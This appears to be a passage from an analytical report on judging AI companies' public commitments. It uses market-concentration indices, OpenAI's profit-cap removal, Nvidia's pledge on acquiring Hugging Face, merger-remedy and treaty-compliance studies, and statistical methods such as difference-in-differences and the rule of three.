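The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. It runs from almost zero, for a market with many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose four companies have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

> 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

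If the two smallest companies merge, the index rises by 400 points:

> 40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400

The increase is always twice the product of the merging companies' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the FTC and the Justice Department presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800, though the companies can try to rebut that presumption. The merger in the example would far exceed both limits, even though it involves the two smallest companies.

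### Chips, computing capacity, models and applications

Concentration is simple to calculate, but the result depends heavily on which market the assessor chooses. The latest full figures for AI hardware cover the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five chip designers by converting their output into Nvidia H100 equivalents. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, about 65.5% of the total, and Google was second with 976,000.

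The best source on who owns computing capacity is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about 25% of all the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that these estimates are based on financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' research and studies of large data centres.

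| Market | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips from five designers | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 21.6%, AMD 5.0%, Amazon 4.9%, Huawei 2.9% | About 4,800 |
| The same, without Google's and Amazon's chips | Nvidia 89.2%, AMD 6.8%, Huawei 4.0% | About 8,000 |
| Computing capacity, by owner | Google about 25%, four other American companies about 46% together | At least 1,150 |
| Frontier models, counting five developers | No reliable shares | At least 2,000 |
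| Applications | No reliable shares | Unknown |

The two rows on chips use the same data. Google and Amazon install most of their chips in their own data centres, so a company that wants to buy chips for its own building has fewer choices than the first row suggests. But the company could rent Google's chips instead of buying Nvidia's, which is a good reason to include them. Including them changes how large the problem is, but both figures are far above 1,800, so concentration is a problem either way.

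For computing capacity, the choice of market could change the conclusion. The figure of 1,150 assumes that the four other American companies own equal shares and that every other owner is tiny. The true index is higher, but probably not by much, since another owner with 5% of the world's capacity would add only 25 points. Although five companies own most of the capacity, the index may well be below the level that American regulators treat as highly concentrated.

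Nobody has reliable market shares for frontier models, partly because measuring by revenue, users or computing power would produce different results. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. OpenAI would then account for at least a fifth of the five companies' combined use. If an assessor leaves out the Chinese developers and treats these five companies as the whole market, the index cannot be below 2,000, its value when all five have equal shares (5 × 20²). That choice of market would therefore determine the verdict before the assessor had collected any data.

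For applications, by contrast, the index can understate concentration because competing products may rely on the same few models. If 20 companies each sold 5% of all AI tutoring software, the index for that market would be 500. But if half of them built on one company's model and half on another's, the index for the models they use would be 5,000. An assessor who looked only at tutoring software would conclude that competition was healthy, even though two suppliers could raise costs for all 20 companies.

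### How far open models trail and how long leaders last

Ownership data arrive slowly, so assessors may also want indicators that change within months. One is how long the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models. A short lag means companies and governments without their own frontier model can soon get something similar without a leading developer's permission.

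Epoch AI calculated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines results from many tests of AI models:

1. It took the open model with the highest score available on that day.
2. It looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. An open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled test results.
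3. It counted the days since that date, and averaged the daily results.

The average lag was four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The 5% rule is lenient. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

The real lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Leading companies also sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may use hosting services that make open models perform worse. The lag also varies by subject. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's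 *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

How often the leading model changes is another fast indicator. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Some of them led by less than the uncertainty in the scores, so a stricter count would include fewer models.

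A new leading model can come from the same company as the last one, however. OpenAI made five of the six models with the longest leads. Its o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. For a promise about concentrated power, the 194 days in a row that OpenAI led are more relevant than how long each model did.

These indicators can improve while ownership becomes more concentrated, as happened between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The lead changed repeatedly in that period, and the five largest owners' share of computing capacity rose by eight percentage points. Both could happen at once partly because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. When one of them overtakes the other, the same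 cloud company may collect rent from both. Similarly, anyone can download an open model for free, but a business serving it to millions of customers still needs chips.

The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their weights. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, made most of the strongest open models in Epoch AI's data. If they stopped publishing, the lag would grow by about a day each day, even if market shares stayed the same. The lag and the turnover are therefore better proxies for how easily others can catch up now than for who will hold power in ten years.

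### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI's promises show why an assessor should judge commitments about money separately from commitments about control. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its 2018 charter commits it to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In 2019, it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money, and it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

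In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It abandoned that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but still removed the profit cap. When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

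The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, including these:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
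- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

All of these conditions concern control, and none restores the cap or limits OpenAI's share of any market. The last condition is the easiest to test, because an assessor only has to compare the membership of the two boards on 28 October 2026. Overlap between the boards also weakens the first condition. When the restructuring closed, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so using their power to remove the company's directors would mostly have meant removing themselves.

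OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate advanced AI, but not now that there are many strong competitors. OpenAI also said it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. It pointed out that the foundation's stake, then worth about $130 billion, made the foundation one of the best-funded charities in the world.

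The rapid turnover of leading models partly supports the argument about competition. But if competition makes enormous profits unlikely, a cap on them would cost investors little, and OpenAI could have kept it. The need for capital is therefore the stronger reason. Investors may pay less for an unusual and complicated claim on profits, even if they never expect to reach the limit.

Whether the public lost money by the change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Call the total eventually paid to all owners V, and the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps C. In simplified form, the nonprofit would have received nothing until V passed C, and then V − C. A constant 26% stake gives it 0.26V. The two are equal when:

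> V − C = 0.26V, so V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35C

Suppose, for illustration, that C were $1 trillion. If OpenAI's owners received $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old structure and $260 billion under the new one. If they received $10 trillion, it would get $9 trillion under the old structure and $2.6 trillion under the new one. New share issues could shrink the nonprofit's 26%. The nonprofit also has the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI hasn't published how many. The nonprofit is therefore better off in ordinary outcomes and probably much worse off in the extreme ones, which were the reason for having a cap.

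| Pledge | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit investors' returns (2019) | Withdrawn or rewritten | The restructuring removed the cap |
| Keep the nonprofit in control (2019) | Met, as a legal matter | The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Avoid uses that unduly concentrate power (2018) | Cannot be checked | Nobody has defined "unduly" or named a measure |

As with Anthropic's pledge to pause, the revision should be recorded separately. "Not met" would be too harsh, since there is no sign that any investor received more than the cap while it applied. The verdict on control covers only the foundation's legal power, which outsiders may never see it use. For the charter's promise, an assessor could track OpenAI's share of the world's computing capacity, which Epoch AI says grew over a year to 10% to 15%. That growth is worth recording, but the word "unduly"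 is too vague to provide a sensible threshold.

### Nvidia's promise about Hugging Face

Nvidia's promise is more specific. On 3 September 2026, the company announced that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). More than 18 million people use the platform to share AI models and data. Nvidia's announcement promised that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". It also said that the platform would keep supporting every developer's models and other companies' chips and cloud services, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware.

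The concentration index can't test this promise. Nvidia designs chips and Hugging Face distributes models, so the purchase wouldn't change Nvidia's share of the chip market, and therefore wouldn't change the index. The worry is that owning a business in one market could affect competition in the other. According to NDTV, Justice Department officials have asked whether owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a main channel for distributing AI to users, and how Nvidia could use the platform against its rivals.

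Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Until then it doesn't control the platform, so the promise is "not yet due". This test gives it at least a year as owner:

> On 30 June 2028, developers can upload, download and deploy models through Hugging Face without Nvidia hardware, on every rival chip and cloud service that Hugging Face supported the day before the sale closed. Since that day, Hugging Face has not refused or removed a model because of who built it or which hardware it runs on.

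A requirement to use Nvidia's chips would mean a verdict of "not met". If Hugging Face dropped support for one rival's chips and kept the others, the verdict would be "partly met", unless that rival had withdrawn or gone out of business. The assessor would need a dated list of supported chips and services from just before closing.

Nvidia could pass this test and still favour its own chips on the platform. Suppose Hugging Face supported each new Nvidia chip on its first day but took six months to support a rival's. Every rival would still have support, as Nvidia promised, but developers would have a reason to buy from Nvidia. SiliconANGLE suggests watching whether rival chipmakers keep an equal place in the documentation, whether optimisation for their chips remains a priority on model pages, and whether Hugging Face's staff still decide the platform's policies. An assessor should publish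 these results separately, since Nvidia never promised equal treatment.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, points to a different safeguard. Nearly all of its software is open source, so dissatisfied users can copy it and start a rival platform. SiliconANGLE considers this stronger than any promise, because Nvidia paid for trust that would disappear if it favoured its own products. The threat probably makes Nvidia unlikely to exclude rivals openly. It is weaker against gradual favouritism, because a copy would start without Hugging Face's 18 million users, each of whom would have to decide that a small annoyance justified moving.

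Another Nvidia purchase may give earlier evidence. In December 2025, Nvidia bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers, and made a similar promise of continued open access and support. That promise is already a year old. It would be useful to know whether SchedMD's customers with rival chips now wait longer for help, although Nvidia may treat a much larger acquisition differently.

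### How regulators checked merger promises years later

The FTC has checked whether promises companies made to win merger approval worked. When it thinks a merger would harm competition, it can let the deal proceed on conditions, usually that the companies sell part of the business to a buyer that will compete with them. In January 2015, it began studying the orders imposing such conditions that it had issued between 2006 and 2012, so the newest were about two years old and the oldest about nine.

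Jones Day's *FTC Merger Remedies Report Signals Tougher Enforcement* (2017) reports that FTC staff studied 89 merger remedies in three ways. For 50 of them, staff interviewed people in the industry and collected sales data. For 15 in familiar retail and local-service industries, such as supermarkets and dialysis clinics, they sent questionnaires to the companies that had bought the divested businesses. For 24 in the pharmaceutical industry, they used the agency's internal information and public data.

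In the 50 detailed cases, FTC staff called a remedy a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years, and a "qualified success" if recovery took longer. About 70% of the orders were successes and another 14% were qualified successes, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer Discusses FTC Merger Remedy Study*. An assessor who looked after one year would have had to guess about many of these orders, because even a full success could take two or three years.

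FTC (2017) reports that remedies that required selling an ongoing business all succeeded, while those that required selling a limited package of assets succeeded less often. A buyer that gets a whole business gets its staff, customers and suppliers, and does not have to find them while competing with the merged company. Remedies also did worse when the companies had merged before the FTC acted, presumably because separating two companies is harder than keeping them apart.

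Remedies for vertical mergers, which join companies at different stages of production, also achieved their goals. These mergers are the closest parallel to Nvidia and Hugging Face, so the result is mildly encouraging, but the study included only a few of them. Those companies were also under legal orders, whereas Nvidia has so far made only a public promise. If the Justice Department made the promise a condition of approval, Nvidia would face penalties for breaking it, and officials could demand the records needed to check compliance.

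Critics were less impressed with the overall result. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017) mainly objects that the FTC was evaluating its own remedies, and adds that close to 20% of the orders in the detailed cases failed to maintain or restore competition. MLex's *FTC merger remedies study provokes plenty of debate* (2017) observes that the favourable findings "surely surprised no one". The FTC had also chosen the definition of success, and its study left out remedies obtained by the Justice Department, the agency now asking about Nvidia.

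A more basic objection to the definition is that it compares competition after the remedy with competition before the merger, rather than with what competition would have been without the merger. If a market was already becoming more competitive, a remedy could pass the FTC's test even if the merger had slowed that change. This could matter a great deal in AI, where a platform may look as open in 2028 as it did in 2026 while the rest of the industry has become much more open, or much less.

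Even so, the FTC had advantages that most assessors of AI promises lack. It specified in its orders which assets had to be sold, it could require companies to supply data, and it had recorded the state of competition before each merger during its original investigations. Outsiders don't have its legal powers, but they can record which chips Hugging Face supports, its response times and its rules before Nvidia takes over.

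## Whether a commitment changed behaviour

Public documents, expert grades and inspections can show that a company kept a commitment, but not whether the commitment changed its behaviour, because the company may have planned to act that way anyway. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the commitment, so an assessor has to estimate it.

### Why the early signatories scored highest

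On Wang and colleagues' rubric, the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum led non-members by an even wider margin. A reader could easily conclude that the commitments worked, since the earlier signatories had done more.

The two findings are nearly the same finding, however. The July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection AI, which scored 37%, below the September average. Signing early did little for the one early signatory outside the Forum. Two extra months also seem too short to produce a gap of 24 points. Several other explanations fit the scores at least as well:

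- The promises matched what these companies already did. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation.
- The companies were building frontier models, which is what the promises were about.
- Journalists, customers and regulators press the leading developers about safety whether or not they have signed anything.
- They publish more, and the rubric gave points only for published evidence.
- The Forum helped them. It has issued technical reports meant partly to make it easier to comply with voluntary commitments.

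Company size explains less than one might expect, because Apple came last and Nvidia got only 50%.

The study can't show which of these explanations is right, because it scored only signatories, and only once. That would require scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. The companies would surely have earned some points without the commitments. For example, all sixteen reported their models' capabilities. A company that sells a model has to tell customers what it can do, and Wang and colleagues note that market forces encourage this reporting.

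### Shallow promises and honest failures

Scholars of international law argued about the same problem in the 1990s. One group, the managerial school, held that states comply with most treaties even when nobody enforces them. Its best-known members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, wrote that noncompliance is "not necessarily, perhaps not even usually" deliberate. They blamed most failures on ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments couldn't control. They had little faith in punishment and instead recommended technical and financial help, more openness and better ways to settle disputes.

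*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance with treaties is high but disputes what this means. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A high compliance rate may therefore show only that they chose promises that were easy to keep. The paper compares relying on that rate to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes without asking how hard the music was.

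They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show why depth matters, they model two countries that each charge 100% tariffs. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better for a while by cheating while the other complies. The only deterrent is that the other country will stop cooperating in response. In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs the threat of two periods of retaliation, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but more generally, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying as a treaty gets deeper.

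The historical evidence mostly fits this argument. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, which was easy to comply with. As trade rules became much more demanding, governments strengthened enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some arms treaties of the late Cold War required deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They doubt that these are real exceptions, because the Soviet Union's collapse makes it hard to say how many weapons it would have built without the treaties. They also point out that some violations were plainly deliberate and can't be explained by vague wording. Under the Washington naval treaty that followed the First World War, for example, Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced.

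The managerial school's account fits the White House commitments, whose ambiguous text often led scorers to disagree. Anthropic's pause pledge fits the account given by Downs and colleagues better. The pledge was clear enough on its main point, and the company withdrew it citing competition, which had made it harder to keep.

The two accounts also lead to different advice. Clearer wording and practical help should raise compliance if companies fail through confusion or lack of capacity. But if they comply only when a promise requires little of them, clearer wording will mostly show how little they promised. An assessor can collect evidence on which account fits by recording, beside each verdict, what the company was already doing when it signed and what the promise required it to add or give up, since "met" means much less if the promise required no change.

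### Did a monetary treaty constrain its signatories?

Recording conduct on the day of signing isn't always enough, because a signatory may have started changing its behaviour earlier. One of the most careful arguments about this concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest. For example, a local company that owes money to a foreign supplier must be able to get the foreign currency to pay. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF offers no direct reward for it.

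Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that promising not to restrict payments changes what governments do because it puts their reputation at stake. A government that reimposes restrictions after making this promise looks unreliable to investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere. The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%, a gap of 50 percentage points. After accounting for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and use of IMF credit, Simmons estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 points less likely.

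von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at the same countries before they signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. In those four years, future signatories already behaved much like countries that had signed. This is what one would expect from the IMF's practice, which was to encourage a government to lift its restrictions first and urge it to sign afterwards. The treaty may therefore have screened countries, by admitting those that were ready to comply, more than it constrained them.

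Controlling for measurable differences can't fully solve this problem, because some of what makes a government sign, such as a sincere belief in open markets, doesn't appear in the data. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, one for which countries would sign, one for restrictions among signatories and one for restrictions among non-signatories. The model allowed unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with unmeasured influences on restricting. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured influences that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict. After accounting for this, von Stein found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

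Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that expects to be held to a promise has reason to make sure it can comply before signing, so some of the improvement before signing could be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and doubted it, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signing, whereas a government that had liberalised to build a reputation would presumably have tried to keep that reputation.

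In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model, which included a variable marking every year after a country signed. That variable perfectly identified countries that had signed, and the method has no valid solution in that situation, although software may still print one. They then re-ran the model without the correction for unmeasured selection. If selection had been the main reason for the smaller estimate, the effect should have returned to about 27 points, but it rose only from 13 to 16. Most of the difference between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country last had restrictions.

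Simmons and Hopkins made their own estimate by matching each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand. They divided the data into six-year periods and compared 66 countries that signed in the fifth year with 1,634 periods in which a country didn't sign. The two countries in a pair had to have restricted payments equally often in the first four years. They also had to be similar on other measures, including openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which served as proxies for a government's will to liberalise. Between 42 and 47 signatories had a good match. In the year after signing, they were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches.

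| Comparison | Estimated reduction in restrictions |
|---|---|
| All signatories against all non-signatories | 50 points |
| Simmons, controlling for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein, also correcting for unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing (95% interval 4 to 43) |

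The matched estimate is the most persuasive because readers can see which countries were compared and look for differences that the matching missed. It is also imprecise, and von Stein's estimate of 13 points lies well inside its interval, though the two studies define the effect somewhat differently. It leaves out about a third of the 66 signatories because they had no comparable non-signatory. If some unmeasured conviction led one country in each pair to sign, matching wouldn't remove its influence. The treaty probably had some effect, but the raw gap of 50 points greatly overstated it.

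Capable researchers with three decades of data on more than a hundred countries still couldn't agree whether the effect lasted beyond a year. Claims to have measured the effect of an AI commitment on a dozen companies over two years therefore warrant scepticism.

### Pooled evidence from treaty studies

One treaty may be unusual, so Hoffman, Baral and colleagues pooled research on many in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). According to the lead author's article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 that met a higher standard of quality.

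Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while treaties in other fields, such as human rights and the environment, mostly did not. Article VIII belongs to one of the two successful fields, so a positive result for it is a weak guide to promises about weapons or safety.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that, of the treaty features negotiators control, only enforcement showed potential to make treaties in the weaker fields more effective. Poirier and Hoffman base advice to policymakers on this finding in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The finding supports what Downs and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds, and it is discouraging for the White House and summit commitments, which had no penalties. But governments that accept enforcement may be the ones that already intend to comply, so some of its apparent benefit could again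 be due to selection.

Pooling many studies reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that the studies share. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study those with good data. Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. A government with a poor human rights record may sign a convention to deflect criticism, and if enough governments do this, signatories will look no better than non-signatories even where the treaty has helped a little.

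The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an important exception. Most of its members have never tried to build nuclear weapons, but many never wanted them. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this by estimating how inclined each state already was to make such commitments. They still found that states that ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. "Mostly failed" describes the average treaty, so an assessor shouldn't use it to dismiss a particular one.

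### Difference-in-differences

A simpler method is to compare how much signatories and non-signatories changed over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of AI companies averages 40 points on a safety index before signing a commitment and 60 a year later. Companies that didn't sign go from 30 to 45. The signatories gained 20 points, but the others gained 15 without signing anything, so the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

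> (60 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 20 − 15 = 5 points

The method assumes that, without the commitment, signatories would have improved as much as non-signatories did, even if the two groups started at different levels. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. If the signatories would have gained 20 points anyway, the commitment had no effect. If they would have gained only 10, its effect was 10 points, twice the estimate. Nobody can observe what they would have gained, but an assessor can check whether the two groups were changing at similar rates before the signing. The IMF countries would have failed that check because future signatories changed course years before they signed.

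Comparing how much signatories and non-signatories improved is difficult for AI commitments, partly because there are few companies. With three signatories and three non-signatories, there are only 20 ways to choose which three of the six are the signatories. Even if the three signatories improved the most, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

Companies also influence each other by hiring each other's staff, copying each other's policies and competing for the same customers. If 5 of the non-signatories' 15 points came from imitating signatories, the commitment's true effect on signatories was 10 points, but the calculation would show only 5. The calculation could instead overstate the effect if a non-signatory became more careless because the commitment restricted its rivals.

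Finally, the series of scores are short, and most start after the commitments were made. The Foundation Model Transparency Index first appeared three months after the July 2023 White House commitments, and the AI Safety Index began several months after the Seoul summit. Neither index can show how companies were changing beforehand.

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is more promising, because the AI Safety Index had graded five of its six signatories three times in the year or so before they signed. The same three editions also graded Z.ai and DeepSeek, which didn't sign. An assessor can therefore test the calculation on periods before the commitment, when the result should be close to zero.

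| Change in average score | Summer to winter 2025 | Winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five future signatories | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Z.ai and DeepSeek | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Apparent effect of an accord that didn't exist | −0.5 | +0.3 |

The method produces a false effect of about one letter grade in each period, first harmful and then helpful, so an apparent gain of 0.3 by summer 2027 would not be evidence that the accord worked. Even a larger gain would be hard to interpret, because the two comparison companies are Chinese and operate under different laws. The Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuit that followed also put pressure mainly on American developers, especially OpenAI.

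Dates can sometimes be more informative than scores. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks by the end of 2023, so the Seoul commitments of May 2024 can't have caused them to. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement. It may have been planning to anyway, or it may have wanted something to show at the summit. The same uncertainty applies to the IMF countries that liberalised before signing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in early February 2025, as the Paris deadline arrived. Three companies are unlikely to have chosen the same fortnight without a shared deadline, so the commitment probably affected when they published. Without it, they might still have published a few months later.

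## How long a record without failure must be

Companies and governments often want to claim that a framework will keep working, and their evidence is usually that it has run for two or three years without a disaster. The strength of that evidence depends on how often disasters would happen if the framework were bad. If disasters would be rare even then, a few years without one is very weak evidence that the framework works.

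### The rule of three

Suppose failures happen at random, at a constant rate of r a year, and that nobody overlooks one. The chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which shrinks as the rate rises. Statisticians conventionally stop taking a rate seriously once it would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test is:

> e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

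This is the rule of three, which doctors also use, counting patients instead of years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about an operation that has had no complications so far.

| Clean years | Highest rate the record leaves plausible | Chance of this record if failures come once a decade |
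|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 a year | 82% |
| 3 | 1 a year | 74% |
| 10 | 3 a decade | 37% |
| 30 | 1 a decade | 5% |
| 300 | 1 a century | Practically zero |

Two years without a failure can't rule out a rate of 1.5 failures a year, and it would take about 300 such years to show that failures happen less than once a century. These rates are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. But an early record is weak evidence, as the last column shows. A framework that allowed one disaster a decade would have no failures in its first two years about four times in five. A clean year is even weaker evidence if failures can go undetected, as the Soviet weapons programme did.

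A clean record may not even show that something new is as safe as what it replaced. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors gave a new dye to 167 patients and saw no reactions. The upper bound on its risk was therefore 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old dye. They would have needed 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new dye was no worse.

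Assessors should also avoid adding up bounds. Suppose a framework is meant to prevent three kinds of failure and none has happened in two years. The bound on each kind is 1.5 failures a year, and the bound on all three together is also 1.5, because no failure of any kind occurred. Adding the three bounds would give 4.5, which is too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the estimate more pessimistic.

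### What ten companies add

Instead of waiting 300 years, an assessor could watch more companies. Ten companies watched for two years make 20 company-years. If none has a failure, the bound is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 failures per company per year, a tenth of the bound from one company over the same two years.

That figure is an average, so it could hold even if one reckless company fails 1.5 times a year and the other nine never do. Pooling also doesn't lower the bound for the industry as a whole, since ten companies with 0.15 failures a year each still have 1.5 between them. If a failure at any one company could hurt everyone, pooling therefore helps a customer choosing a typical supplier more than it helps the public.

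The calculation also assumes that companies fail for separate reasons. In practice they rent computing power from the same few suppliers and face the same competitive pressure. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all issued new versions of their safety frameworks between February and April 2026, which hints at how closely they follow one another. Suppose that a share s of each company's failures comes from causes that strike all ten at once. In any year, separate causes have ten chances to show themselves and a shared cause has only one, so two clean years are worth:

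> 2 × [10(1 − s) + s] company-years

| Share of failures with a common cause | Company-years the record is worth | Upper bound per company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.15 a year |
| Half | 11 | 0.27 a year |
| Nine tenths | 3.8 | 0.79 a year |
| All | 2 | 1.5 a year |

Pooling is still useful when half of the causes are shared, and it loses most of its value only when nearly all of them are. Nobody has measured the shared fraction, s, for AI companies. It is probably higher for the failures people worry about most, such as a race in which all developers drop their safeguards together.

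### From a bound to a probability

A regulator deciding whether to rely on a framework for thirty years needs the probability that it will last, which the rule of three doesn't provide. Bayes' rule can provide it, but only if the regulator first states a prior, which is how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the record began.

Pierre-Simon Laplace used the simplest prior in the eighteenth century. Let q be the chance that a year is good, and treat every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n good years in a row is the average of qⁿ over all those values, which is 1 ÷ (n + 1). The chance of n + m good years is likewise 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m years are all good, once n have been:

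> (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After three years without failure, the chance of thirty more is 4 ÷ 34, or about 12%. To be 90% confident of thirty more, the regulator would need a record of 269 years without failure.

The 12% is too pessimistic for most frameworks, because the "uniform" prior assumes an even chance of failure in the first year. Few people would set up a framework they thought that likely to fail. The Jeffreys prior, which is also supposed to be neutral, puts more weight on values of q near 0 and 1, and it changes the 12% to 31%. Winkler and colleagues found that supposedly neutral priors disagreed in a similar way in the dye example. They conclude that no prior is neutral when no failure has occurred, and that an assessor does better to use a prior based on real knowledge.

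This kind of knowledge can often be expressed as an imaginary earlier record. A regulator who thinks comparable frameworks fail about once in 20 years can start by counting one failure and 19 good years. With one imagined failure and b imagined good years, the formula becomes (b + n) ÷ (b + n + m).

| Prior belief | Chance of 30 good years before any record | After three good years |
|---|---|---|
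| Uniform | 3% | 12% |
| One failure in 20 years | 39% | 42% |
| One failure in 100 years | 77% | 77% |

In the lower rows, almost all of the final figure comes from the prior, and the three real years hardly change it. A regulator who started out fairly optimistic stays fairly optimistic. Anyone who cites three good years as grounds for confidence in the next thirty is therefore mostly restating what they believed at the start.

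So it matters where the prior comes from. Winkler and colleagues set the prior's average to the old dye's risk and assumed a 95% chance that the new dye was less than five times as dangerous. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate of the risk fell from 0.15% to 0.022%. Their upper bound was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

Those reassuring figures show how a prior can build in a conclusion without anyone noticing. The data were weak, because even if the new dye were exactly as risky as the old one, there was a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react. The estimate fell to a seventh of its starting value because the curve that fitted the two assumptions also gave a probability of about two thirds to a risk below one in a million. A doctor who agreed with both assumptions might well have rejected that implication.

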